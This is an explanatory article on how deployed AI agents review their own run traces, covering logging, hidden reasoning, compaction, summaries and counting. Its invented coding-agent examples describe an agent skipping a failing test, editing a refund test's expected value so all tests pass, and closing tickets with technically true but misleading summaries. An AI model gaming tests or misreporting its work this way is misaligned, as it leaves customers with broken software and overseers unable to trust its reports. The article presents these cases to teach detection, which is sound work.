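# How deployed AI agents review their own run histories, and what such self-review can reveal

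## What it means for an agent to review its own runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and search for information. Each attempt at a task leaves a record of the instructions, the text the model wrote, the tools it called and the results they returned. In self-review, the same agent, or another copy of the same model, examines these records, usually to find mistakes and change how the agent works. Self-review is appealing because an agent in daily use produces far more records than its owners can read, and the model can read code and logs at any hour. It is less clear whether the model can review its own work reliably.

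### One run of a coding agent

A hypothetical coding agent handles 400 tickets a month for a software company, each a short request to fix or change something. One ticket reports that the export function leaves the last row off a customer's list of invoices. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a text from standing instructions, the ticket and a description of the available tools. The model reads this text and writes a request to search the code for the export function. The model can't run the search itself, so the harness does, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Over a few more exchanges, the model finds the faulty line, changes it and requests a run of the test suite. Of the 212 tests, 211 pass and a time zone test fails. The model writes that the failure looks unrelated to its change, marks the test to be skipped, runs the suite again and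 closes the ticket with the message "Fixed, all tests pass."

That attempt, from first instruction to stop, is a run, and the full step-by-step record of it is a trace. Usage varies: some products speak of sessions, and papers often call the trace a trajectory or transcript. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write a run on a task as a sequence:

τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

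Each *a* is an action, such as a model call or a tool call, and each *o* is something made available to the agent, such as a tool's reply or a user's message. In the invented run, a₁ could be the search request and o₁ the list of matching files. The sequence does not include the computation inside the model that led from one observation to the next action.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a large language model plus a harness, which constructs the prompts, calls external tools and tracks the state of the work. The harness is therefore another place to look for the source of a fault, and another place to fix it. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models, tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take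 in, so engineers had the harness reset that text. According to the same post, such fixes can become outdated when a better model arrives.

This limit is the context window, the amount of text that a model can process at one time. Long runs can outgrow it. Each new run also "begins with no memory of what came before," according to Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat. To carry information over, developers give the agent a memory store, a set of files or entries that outlast a run and that the harness shows to the model in later ones. Suppose the invented agent ends its run by saving a note there: "The time-zone test is unreliable. Skip it." The next run on the export code will begin with that advice in view, even if it is wrong.

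A complete trace can still leave open whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the model. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the invented agent's closing message is accurate about the last test command but misleading about the software, since nobody yet knows whether the time-zone code works.

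### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes it using two levels. The object level does the task, and the meta level contains a model of the object level and uses it to direct that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, and it can start, continue, stop or change an activity. The object level has no model of the meta level. Control returns no information of its own, so a system also needs monitoring to detect whether its corrections worked.

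Their own research shows that the loop can fail even when control works, because monitoring can be inaccurate. In one experiment, college students were told to study each item for as long as they liked, until they were sure they would recall everything. On the test they recalled 49 percent. They had stopped studying when they judged themselves ready (control), but that judgment was far off (monitoring). Nelson and Narens concluded that researchers should treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, and study them as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn where it distorts. A psychologist can collect reports of confidence and compare them with later test scores without assuming that the reports are accurate, and this method doesn't require the reports to come from a human.

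In the invented company, fixing tickets belongs to the object level, while reading traces and correcting the saved notes belong to the meta level. If a reviewer spots the skipped test but nobody corrects the note, the company has monitoring without control. Upreti and colleagues think this is common in current agents, whose models can have usable signals about their own reliability and still fail to act on them. They add that the usual loops in which an agent reflects and tries again mostly revise one local answer and don't regulate the run as a whole. Their paper proposes measurements but reports no experiment of its own, so the claim relies on earlier work, including a benchmark of sixteen models in which self-knowledge often failed to transfer from one kind of task to another.

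Computer scientists had built versions of this loop well before language models could do such work. In 2005, Anderson and Perlis's *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* proposed a "metacognitive loop" to address brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail completely when circumstances shift slightly outside its specification. The system notes an anomaly, defined as a deviation from expected values or outcomes, then assesses it and guides a response into place. One of the paper's examples is a robot vehicle in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors did not register. The robot could have begun to get out of trouble, without any knowledge of fences, by checking whether it was moving forward as expected.

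*The Metacognitive Loop*, a later paper by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues from the same research group, describes the loop as a separate module attached to a "host" system, with a small stock of general responses such as trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment or giving up. The module also monitors its own repairs. The group attached one to a program that took spoken-style orders about trains. A user says "Send the Boston train to New York", the program picks one of several trains in Boston, and the user objects with "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program sent the same train again. With the module, the program treated the repeated order as a contradiction, identified a wrong choice of train as a possible cause, and chose another.

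The group also tried the idea on programs that learn from rewards. These programs moved around a grid of 64 squares for 10,000 steps, and then the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. One crude module discarded the learned strategy and started over after its expectations had failed a fixed number of times. It beat the ordinary learners when the change was large. Another module, which chose among several responses, did better than the ordinary learners overall but somewhat worse after medium-sized changes. These were small, closed worlds, and the designers supplied the initial expectations.

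An event in a run is an anomaly only relative to some expectation. On the grid, the expectation was a number, and a program could compare it with the reward received. For a software ticket, the skipped test counts as an anomaly only if someone has written down that the agent must not skip tests, or if the reviewer already holds that standard. A language model learns many standards in training, so it can review a run for which nobody wrote any rules. Its reviews still call for caution, because if the model didn't apply a standard when it did the work, a copy of the model may not apply it when checking that work.

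Papers on language models use the word metacognition much more loosely than Nelson and Narens did. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Often the word means only that a model reflected on its output and revised it. Some researchers reserve it for judgments of competence that draw on a model's internal representations. Another definition is the ability to maintain performance by switching strategy when the task changes, with observable signs of the switch. An agent could meet this last definition but not the one before it, so a claim that an agent "has metacognition" is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured. Self-review is a plainer term, meaning that an agent examines its own runs, regardless of how it does so or how well.

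### During a run, after it and across many

An agent that reviews its work during a run can still fix mistakes before the run ends. The hypothetical agent could stop before skipping the time-zone test, reread its steps and investigate the failure. But it would have only partial evidence, because there is no outcome yet. It would also be reviewing its work in the same context window where it did that work, which includes the remark that the failure "looks unrelated".

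After a run, the record is complete, and outside evidence may have arrived, such as a customer reopening the ticket. The harness can prompt the model to review the run at the end of the same conversation, or it can give the trace to a fresh copy of the model. Either way, the findings come too late to change the original attempt. They may lead to a second attempt, but they are mainly useful for later runs.

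Reviewing many runs can reveal patterns that no single trace contains. One skipped test could be a reasonable judgment. If the invented agent skipped the same test in 31 of the month's 400 runs, most of them after the note appeared in its memory store, the skipping looks like a habit with a cause. In the procedure OpenAI describes in a guide for developers, the reviewer runs checks on each completed run, turns each trace into a compact document, looks for behaviour that recurs across the collection, and then examines one important pattern closely to find where a person should look next. The documents need to be compact because hundreds of long traces are unlikely to fit into one context window. A review on this scale therefore depends on counts and summaries, and carries over any errors in them.

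### Reading a record and introspecting

Suppose a reviewer of the invented run writes, "The agent skipped the test because it was trying to close the ticket quickly." The trace contains the remark about an unrelated failure and the command that skipped the test. Given the same trace, a human developer or a model from another company would have the same evidence as the reviewer. Any of them could infer a motive from it, and the inference might be a good one. To report what actually produced the decision inside the model, the reviewer would need some access to the model's internal state at that step. Introspection here means a report about one's own internal states that draws on those states and not only on the visible record.

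Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for it:

- **Accuracy.** The description has to be correct.
- **Grounding.** The description has to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but it may just be repeating what training taught it to say.
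- **Internality.** The influence has to stay inside the model and must not pass through text that the model has already produced.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has to register the state as a state of its own before or while reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it blurts out the word "love" when someone asks what it is thinking about, the answer may be correct without any such recognition.

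A review of a trace fails the internality condition. Lindsey's example is a model that notices strange replies earlier in a conversation and concludes that a user has tricked it past its safety training. He calls this kind of ability pseudo-introspective, though useful in practice. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same condition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It treats privileged access, meaning information that an outsider with the same input could not recover, as necessary but not sufficient, because everything a language model computes passes through its hidden states anyway. The two standards differ on what to call introspection, but both exclude conclusions that a model draws by reading a log.

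A copy of the same model shares its weights with the agent whose run it reviews. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one run to the next. The copy does not share the agent's activations, the internal states at issue here, which are the numbers a model computes from a particular text as it reads and writes. An ordinary trace stores text but not activations. A reviewer that starts the next morning receives that text inside a new prompt, with an instruction to look for errors, and computes new activations from the whole prompt. (Feeding the identical text in the identical order to the same weights would recompute nearly the same activations, but a review prompt changes the input.) Having the same weights may help the reviewer guess what a model of its kind tends to do, but that guess is not based on any memory of the run.

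An agent questioned at the end of the same conversation may be able to draw on internal evidence, because the activations from earlier steps still feed into what the model computes next. Lindsey found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did this. When he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, the model described the word as an accident. When he also inserted a representation of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. He stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. If the harness replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary, a process called compaction, the model presumably loses the internal evidence from that part.

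### The order of the work

A full self-review has seven stages: recording the runs, counting what happens across them, locating the step where a failed run went wrong, judging the quality of the work, explaining why the agent acted as it did, changing something, and testing whether the change and the review behind it were any good. Errors made in early stages carry into later ones. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes a shorter version of this process, which goes from traces to human and model feedback, then to tests that developers can rerun, and then to proposed changes in the harness. For the invented agent, the change could be as small as deleting one line from the memory store. Testing whether the deletion helped would require another month of tickets or a rerun of old ones.

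## What the run record keeps and what summaries lose

A self-review can use only what the harness saved. By the next morning, the customer's files may have changed, an outside service may return different results, and the model's activations from the run are gone. Whoever sets up the logging therefore decides, usually before anything has gone wrong, which questions a later review can answer.

### What a usable record contains

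For the invented export ticket, the record should begin with the full text the model received: the standing instructions, the ticket, the tool descriptions and any notes from the memory store. If the harness leaves the notes out of the record, a reviewer may see the agent skip the time-zone test in a later run and be unable to learn that a saved note advised it. The record also needs the model's output and every tool call with its exact arguments. For an edit, these should include the path and the changed lines, because an entry such as "edited a file" doesn't show whether the agent changed the product or one of its tests.

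The harness should record raw tool results. A reviewer can judge whether the time-zone test's failure really looked unrelated from the full error message, but not from the single word "failed". When the run ends, the harness should also save the resulting state, here the final code and the list of tests it skips, because a transcript alone may not show the outcome.

Model versions, harness versions and settings belong in the record because they can change while the agent looks the same from outside. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude Opus 4.8 does no written reasoning before it answers unless the request asks for it, while on Claude Opus 5 such reasoning is on by default. A company that swapped one model for the other and kept its code would get different behaviour, and might blame a prompt edit from the same week. Times and costs are useful for a humbler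 reason. A run that used four times as many tokens as its neighbours is a good one to open first. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a record designed for an agent to read. It has a directory for each harness version tested, containing the source code, scores and traces. The paper recommends machine-readable files, consistent names, a folder structure that lets simple text searches work, and a small command-line program that can show the differences between two runs. It offers this advice as engineering experience, not as a scientific claim.

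### What the harness logs and what the agent writes

When the hypothetical agent requests a test run, the harness, rather than a model, records the command and the test program's output. The model writes the remark that the failure "looks unrelated" and the message "Fixed, all tests pass." These are good evidence that the model wrote those words at that step, but much weaker evidence about the software. A record should label every entry with its origin so that reviewers can tell the two kinds apart.

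Labels showing who wrote a piece of text matter most when the text is copied into a new context. The agent's saved note about the time-zone test is only the model's opinion, but in the next run's prompt it may appear a few lines below instructions from the company's engineers and be mistaken for policy. Similarly, when an agent writes a progress report to a file and later opens that file, the harness correctly logs the contents as a tool result, but they are still the agent's claims.

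The agent should not be able to edit the log, and it should not produce its own scores. Lee and colleagues recommend that a separate program run the evaluations and write the results to disk. They recommend this for convenience, but it also keeps the agent from grading its own proposals.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

Many current models write out their working before they answer or call a tool. They restate the task, try approaches and check intermediate results in text that providers call thinking or reasoning. This text would be an obvious place to look for why the invented agent skipped a test, but developers rarely see it, and it does not always reflect the real cause of a decision. The table combines Anthropic's guide with one from OpenAI, an earlier version of that guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and two from Google, *Gemini thinking* and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*.

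| Provider | Reasoning text in a reply by default | What a developer can switch on | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, newest Claude models | None, only an encrypted copy | A summary | Stays in the model's context |
| OpenAI | None | A summary, on models that support it | Stays by default in GPT-5.6, left out by default in earlier models |
| Google, Gemini | None | A summary | Travels in encrypted signatures that the harness has to send back |

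Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In a sample reply from OpenAI's earlier guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The developer pays for these tokens and can log how many there are, but can't read them.

At Anthropic, reasoning summaries are written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, which never receives them. Several new Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for a person who is watching. A developer who has switched summaries on can't distinguish these updates from summarised reasoning, so the log may mix the agent's reasoning with text it wrote for an audience.

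The last column of the table matters when the review happens at the end of the same conversation. In Anthropic's system, a turn runs from a user's message through all the tool calls to the finished reply, so an entire run can be one turn. On older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the API (the interface through which the harness calls the model) strips out all earlier thinking when a new user message arrives. If the user then asks "Why did you skip that test?", the model answers from the visible transcript, without the reasoning that the question is about.

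With newer models, the run record keeps the reasoning, but a model can use it only in its original context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block of thinking are the same as when it was produced. If they differ, the request fails, or the developer can choose to let it proceed without the block. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but the check also affects honest reviewers. A fresh copy of the model with a new prompt ("find the errors in this run") can't use the encrypted reasoning in the trace. In many cases, a different model can't use it either. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the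 earlier reasoning, and OpenAI's API omits it when a conversation moves from one model family to another.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply does not reliably get around this, because Anthropic's API may refuse such requests on its newer models. An agent that reviews its run in the original conversation can therefore use text that it may be unable to copy into the log.

### Compaction and cleared results

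Compaction removes visible text as well. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude summarises older turns, while the developer can keep recent turns word for word. Anthropic suggests that developers write their own summary instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that instead produces an encrypted item, which OpenAI does not intend people to interpret. A reviewer who finds one in a log can see that compaction happened but can't check what it kept.

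Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective method. When the context grows past a set size, the API replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders. The tool calls stay unless the developer chooses to clear them too. After enough steps, the example agent could still see that it had run the test suite, but not which tests had failed.

These methods change what the model sees, but the company can still keep a full record if the harness writes every event to a separate log before anything shortens the context. OpenAI tells developers that they may drop everything before the latest compaction item from the list they send, to keep requests small and quick. If that list is also the company's only record, the earlier part of the run is permanently lost.

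The log should include the compaction, with the text of the summary where it is readable. Suppose the standing instructions forbid changes to a certain file, a summary at step 45 omits the rule, and the agent changes the file at step 50. A reviewer needs both the original rule and the shortened context to see that the agent no longer had the rule in front of it. Some harnesses are designed to limit such losses. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, describes a setting that warns the model to save notes to memory before compaction starts. Like the summary, these notes are the agent's own account of its work.

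### An experiment with scores, summaries and traces

Lee and colleagues measured how much a reviewer loses when it reads summaries instead of traces. In their system, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) examines earlier harnesses, the code around a model, and writes new ones. A program then tests each new harness on a fixed set of tasks and stores the results, and the cycle repeats. The model inside the harness never changes, so any gain must come from the harness.

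In this comparison, the model inside the harness was GPT-OSS-120B, and it classified texts. It received labelled examples one at a time, the harness updated a memory, and the model then labelled new cases. In one dataset, the model had to choose which of 215 criminal charges fitted a case description. In another, it had to identify a disease from a list of symptoms, and in the third, the chemicals needed to make a molecule. A harness could help by choosing useful earlier examples to show with each new case.

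The researchers ran the search with three levels of access. The reviewing agent could always read the harness code and the scores. In one condition it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it received the full traces. The last column shows the number of runs that scored above a baseline in which the model saw no examples.

| What the reviewing agent could read | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Runs above the baseline |
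|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

With traces, even the median harness beat the best one from either of the other conditions. Summaries raised the median by only 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries don't recover the missing information and "may even hurt by compressing away diagnostically useful details." The evidence for harm is thin, consisting of a best score 2.6 points lower and a count three lower, with no error bars. The 15-point gap in favour of traces is much harder to attribute to luck, though the harnesses within one search are not independent. One lucky find early on can improve all the harnesses that follow and so raise the median.

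A plausible reason for the gap is that a summariser has to decide what matters before anyone knows what the problem is. Another of their searches, on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks, gives an example. The reviewing agent found runs in which the working agent had essentially solved the task and then spent 30 to 60 more steps checking its answer. It traced this to the harness, where each checking command reset a marker that meant "finished", so the same checklist came up again. A score would have shown only a failure. The reviewer needed the order of the steps to connect the loop to two lines of code. Removing those lines lowered the score, however, so even a precise diagnosis from a detailed trace has to be tested to find out whether acting on it helps.

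### Searching files instead of reading everything

One evaluation in the study could produce up to 10 million tokens. Earlier systems of this type gave the model between 100 and 30,000 tokens at each step. No context window in the study could hold the full history, so the reviewing agent treated it as a collection of files. It used the standard commands `grep`, which finds lines containing a given string, and `cat`, which prints a file.

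In the TerminalBench-2 search, the agent opened a median of 82 files per cycle, with a range of 69 to 99. Of the files it opened, 41 percent were harness code, 40 percent were traces, and only 6 percent were scores or summaries. The table covers a different search, so these figures show that an agent can work this way, but not that searching through files produced the 15-point gain.

The comparison has several limits. It covered a single family of tasks with one reviewing agent. All three conditions had the same access to code, so differences in access cannot explain the result. But Opus 4.6 was reading the traces of another company's model, so the result concerns the value of records to any reviewer and gives no special support to self-review. The TerminalBench-2 experiments included Opus 4.6 as the working model, but the researchers did not repeat the three-way comparison there. The accuracies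 also come from the cases that guided the search. The selected harness reached 48.6 percent on new test cases from the same datasets, but the researchers give no such figure for the conditions without traces. Whether searches of this kind yield lasting gains is a separate dispute. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no advantage over simple repeated attempts on command-line tasks, but a real one in long games.

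### The case for summaries

Reading full traces takes many tokens. If each of the invented agent's 400 monthly runs produced 100,000 tokens, the month's traces would total 40 million. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 120,000, which fits in a 200,000-token context window. A reviewer could then compare all the runs at once, but only roughly.

A longer prompt can also make a model less accurate. One reason Anthropic gives for compaction is that response quality falls as a conversation grows, but it provides no measurements. Lee and colleagues provide modest evidence by comparing prompts with 32 worked examples to prompts with all the available examples on nine further classification datasets. The fuller prompts did worse on seven of the nine, and average accuracy fell from 69.6 to 68.2 percent. Those prompts were only a few thousand tokens long and contained examples, not traces, so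 the finding may not apply to the review of long runs.

Their main result is consistent with this. The harness they selected gave the model about 11,400 tokens of extra context per case. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a rival method that builds up notes by reflecting on past cases, used 50,800 tokens and scored 7.7 points lower. The working model did well with a short, carefully chosen prompt. The reviewing agent did best with access to everything, but it also loaded only the files it chose to open.

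A summary loses little when the run is simple. Lee and colleagues accept that short written reflections work well when a run is one prompt, one answer and one score. The invented agent's runs last dozens of steps, and a mistake at step 18 may not show until step 38. For runs like these, summaries are better for choosing which traces to open than for replacing them.

### What happens when notes are rewritten

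The losses can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own notes. The invented agent's memory store might first contain the line "Time-zone test failed on 3 March, cause unknown, export code had just changed." A later run shortens it to "Time-zone test sometimes fails for unknown reasons." Another run turns that into "The time-zone test is unreliable. Skip it." Each version is a fair reading of the one before, but the last gives an instruction that the original failure didn't justify, and the clue about the export code is gone.

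Small losses compound over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite kept 95 percent of the details, 20 rewrites would leave about 36 percent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A model can also lose most of the detail in a single step when it has to rewrite a large body of notes and returns a much shorter text, a failure called context collapse.

Never rewriting the notes also causes problems. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how agents add to their memory stores as they work, until the stores fill up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. The company's experimental remedy, also called Dreams, is a separate job in which Claude reads the memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past runs, then writes a new store. Reading the transcripts gives Claude a chance to recover details that earlier notes left out. The job doesn't change the old store, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one.

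Judgment is still needed, because the job replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, which may be wrong. If an engineer's old note reads "Never skip the time-zone test" and the agent's newer note recommends skipping it, the job keeps the agent's note. The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts. At 400 runs a month, the invented company would have to split the work into at least four jobs or choose which runs to include.

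### Sixty steps and one accurate summary

A second invented ticket shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. A customer reports that discounted invoices are sometimes a cent too high. The agent takes 60 steps to handle the ticket, and the harness logs them all.

| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1–17 | Searches the code and finds the function that calculates discounts |
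| 18 | Changes the function so that it rounds down |
| 23 | Test run: 209 pass, 3 fail |
| 24–37 | Repairs two other functions that relied on the old rounding |
| 38 | Test run: 211 pass, 1 fails. The refund test expected 10.05 and got 10.04 |
| 41 | Edits the refund test so that it expects 10.04 |
| 42 | Test run: 212 pass |
| 43–59 | Tidies the code and writes a description of the change |
| 60 | Closes the ticket |

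The summary reads, "Corrected the rounding of discounted invoices and updated related files. All tests pass." All of this is true. The refund test is a related file, and the agent did update it. But some customers may now receive a cent too little when they return something, and the test that would have caught the problem contains the wrong amount.

It is also possible that the edit at step 41 was correct. If the company wants refunds to follow the new rounding rule, the old test was out of date. To decide, a reviewer needs the failure at step 38, the edit at step 41 and the company's policy on refunds. Neither the summary nor a perfect test score gives the reviewer a reason to look for any of them.

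If compaction had replaced the first 45 steps with a summary, the agent would have had only that summary of them to consult when asked at the end whether it had done anything questionable. If the harness had instead cleared old tool results, the edit at step 41 would still be visible but the failure at step 38 would not, so the edit would look like routine maintenance. With the complete log, a short script could find the problem without a model by listing every change to a test file between a failed test run and a successful one.

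### Summaries that point to their evidence

The company doesn't have to choose between the log and the summary. It can keep the log as the bottom layer, with a permanent number for each step. Above it, a program can calculate plain facts such as the result of every test run, the files changed and the cost. A model then writes the summary, and every line has to cite the steps behind it:

- Changed discounts to round down (step 18) and repaired two functions that used the old rule (steps 24–37).
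- The refund test then failed, with 10.04 instead of the expected 10.05 (step 38).
- Changed the expected refund in the test to 10.04 (step 41).
- All 212 tests passed after that change (step 42).

Notes that cover many runs form the top layer, and they cite both the run and the step. *Dreams on Paper* (2026), the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk by Brian Douglas, proposes a similar design in which every observation about past runs would carry a "receipt" with the session, the turn and the outcome that led to it. Summaries of single sessions would make the traces searchable, so that a model need not reread them all. Douglas heads a company that makes software for recording agents, and the abstract reports no test results. The experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't show whether such a design would work, since none of its three conditions tested summaries as an index to the traces.

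Citations make a false line easier to catch, because a reviewer can open the cited step and compare. They do little to reveal omissions. The line "All tests pass (step 42)" would be accurate and correctly cited even if the model had left the refund test out of the summary. A program can help by listing every step that changed a file but isn't cited in the summary. In this case, the list would have included step 41. People should also read a few complete traces chosen at random, including some from runs that appear to have gone well.

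If the note about the time-zone test cited its source, an engineer could see in a minute that the advice rests on one failure on 3 March and an untested guess about its cause. The citation is useful only while the trace exists, and a company can't always keep traces full of customers' invoices. If the invented company deletes its traces after 90 days, it could first save the steps its notes cite, without the customers' details.

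## Counting across runs with aggregate statistics

An engineer who opens the trace from 3 March can confirm that the time-zone test failed that day, but needs to look at other runs to learn whether it fails once a year or twice a week.

Recurring errors, gradual drift, rising costs and needless repetition are hard to see in one trace. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents attempt each of 500 software tasks four times. For a given model and task, the most expensive attempt used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The expensive attempts contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, and they were hardly more successful than the mid-priced ones. An agent reviewing a single trace could see that it opened a file five times, but it would have to compare other attempts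 at the same task to see that two might have been enough.

### Defining what to count

Suppose a reviewer reports that the invented agent "skips tests 8 percent of the time" because it skipped the time-zone test in 31 of 400 runs. That figure means little until someone specifies four things.

- **The event.** A skip could mean disabling a test, deleting it, or changing the result it expects, as the agent did with the refund test. The definition also has to settle whether two skips in one run count once or twice.
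- **The denominator.** An agent has little reason to skip a test that passes. If the time-zone test failed in 62 of the 400 runs, the agent skipped it in half of the runs where the question arose.
- **The period.** Suppose 4 of the 31 skips fell in the 150 runs before the agent saved its note, and 27 in the 250 runs after. The rate rose from 2.7 to 10.8 percent, which the monthly figure hides.
- **The source of truth.** This is the record that settles disputes. For skipped tests it should be the harness log.

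Even events that sound obvious need explicit counting rules. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project on coding-agent traces, has to recognise compaction from token counts alone. It counts a step as a compaction only if the context shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens, the level before the drop was at least 75 percent of the session's peak, and the context doesn't return to 75 percent of its pre-drop level within three steps. The last condition excludes brief drops caused by branching or editing a conversation. Any of these thresholds is debatable, but everyone who applies them to the same log will get the same count.

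The invented company might start with four measures:

| Measure | Event | Denominator | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | A run disables a test that failed earlier in that run | Runs with at least one failed test | Harness log |
| Repetition | A tool call repeats an earlier one exactly, with no file changed in between | All tool calls | Harness log |
| Success rate | A ticket stays closed for 14 days | All tickets attempted | Ticket system |
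| Cost per success | Every token billed, including those of failed runs | Tickets that stay closed for 14 days | Provider's bill and ticket system |

Because of the 14-day wait, March's success rate isn't final until the middle of April. Cost is also easy to misread, because token use can grow much faster than the number of steps. In the agents that Bai and colleagues studied, the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so input tokens accounted for most of the cost. If each step adds *c* tokens, the total input over *n* steps is about *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. At 2,000 tokens a step, a run of 30 steps takes in 930,000 tokens and a run of 60 steps takes in 3.66 million. The bill rises less steeply, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. A few very long runs can also dominate the average, so the company should look at the median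 as well.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Language models often miscount over long texts, even when each item is easy to judge. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) gave models long collections of short texts and asked questions such as how many had a certain label. They chose texts that models could easily label one at a time, but with 128,000 tokens of input, most models still scored below 50 percent. The difficulty was in finding the relevant items and adding them up, not in labelling them. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.2 percent on 199 *Oolong* questions when it received the full text and 71.8 percent as part of a coding agent.

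These are 2025 models, and newer ones may count better. But *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (October 2026) found that small open models had similar trouble with questions about agents' own traces. Its system, TallyMem, keeps a ledger of events and computes the count from it. With Qwen3-8B writing the final answers, TallyMem got 83.1 percent right, compared with 54.3 percent when the same model read the long record. Part of this gap arose because the test setup cut out the middle of records that were too long, which caused most of the failures on software traces. The larger Qwen3-32B still miscounted when it could see every relevant step, mostly by counting too many.

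TallyMem did not always beat reading alone. On 20 traces that fitted in full in the context window, Qwen3-8B answered one type of question correctly at least 90 percent of the time just by reading them. TallyMem fell to 75 percent on the hardest version of that question, and in each error the model had recounted for itself. A harness should therefore put the computed figure into the report without asking a model to restate it.

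Code can also fail by returning an exact count of the wrong thing. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) states that a program returns an exact result if the code is correct and receives the relevant records. Some questions put to TallyMem concerned commands with a non-zero exit code, which signals an error. The ledger offered no way to select these commands. The closest available category, events marked as failures, picked out the wrong ones, and accuracy on these questions stayed at 22.2 percent.

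A simple search can't find every run in which the agent "gave up too early", because recognising such events takes judgment. A model can instead label each run separately, and a program can add up the labels. Bertsch and colleagues used this method to find out why DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so badly on part of their benchmark. They read some of its traces, agreed on a list of suspicious behaviours, and had GPT-5.6-Luna mark each behaviour as present or absent in 2,400 randomly selected traces. DeepSeek-R1 never gave an answer in 56.3 percent of them. The labels can still be wrong, so testing the review includes correcting rates for the reviewer's errors.

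### Models' estimates of their own time and tokens

It would be simpler to ask the agent how long its runs take or how much they cost. Experiments suggest that it doesn't know.

Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict their own token use before each of the 500 tasks. The agent could inspect the code and run commands first. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Every model underestimated, and the predictions for input tokens stayed low even when the true figures ran into the millions. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, spent more than twice as much on making the prediction as on doing the task. Such estimates might still help to pick out unusually expensive tasks, but they are no substitute for the bill. (Predictions of success, as opposed to cost, have problems of their own.)

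Models are worse at estimating time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was three to four times too long. Estimates made afterwards weren't much better. GPT-4o reported 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates could be too short instead, and GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for ten-minute runs. Six tasks is a small sample and these models are no longer new, but Garikaparthi's explanation doesn't depend on a model's age: a model receives text, not elapsed time, and its speed depends on hardware and network delays that the text doesn't mention.

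In the study, OLMo3-7B, a small open model, estimated after finishing its tasks that they had taken about 30 seconds, close to the actual 27. But its predictions before the tasks had no relationship to which ones took longer, so Garikaparthi thinks the match was probably a coincidence. A model that always answered "30 seconds" could do as well on average. The harness can instead calculate a run's duration by subtracting its start time from its end time.

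### A total that falls while both parts rise

A correct count can mislead too. The invented company sorts tickets into easy and hard before the agent starts, and records how many succeed in each of two consecutive months.

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets | 270 of 300 (90%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Hard tickets | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| All tickets | 310 of 400 (77.5%) | 274 of 400 (68.5%) |

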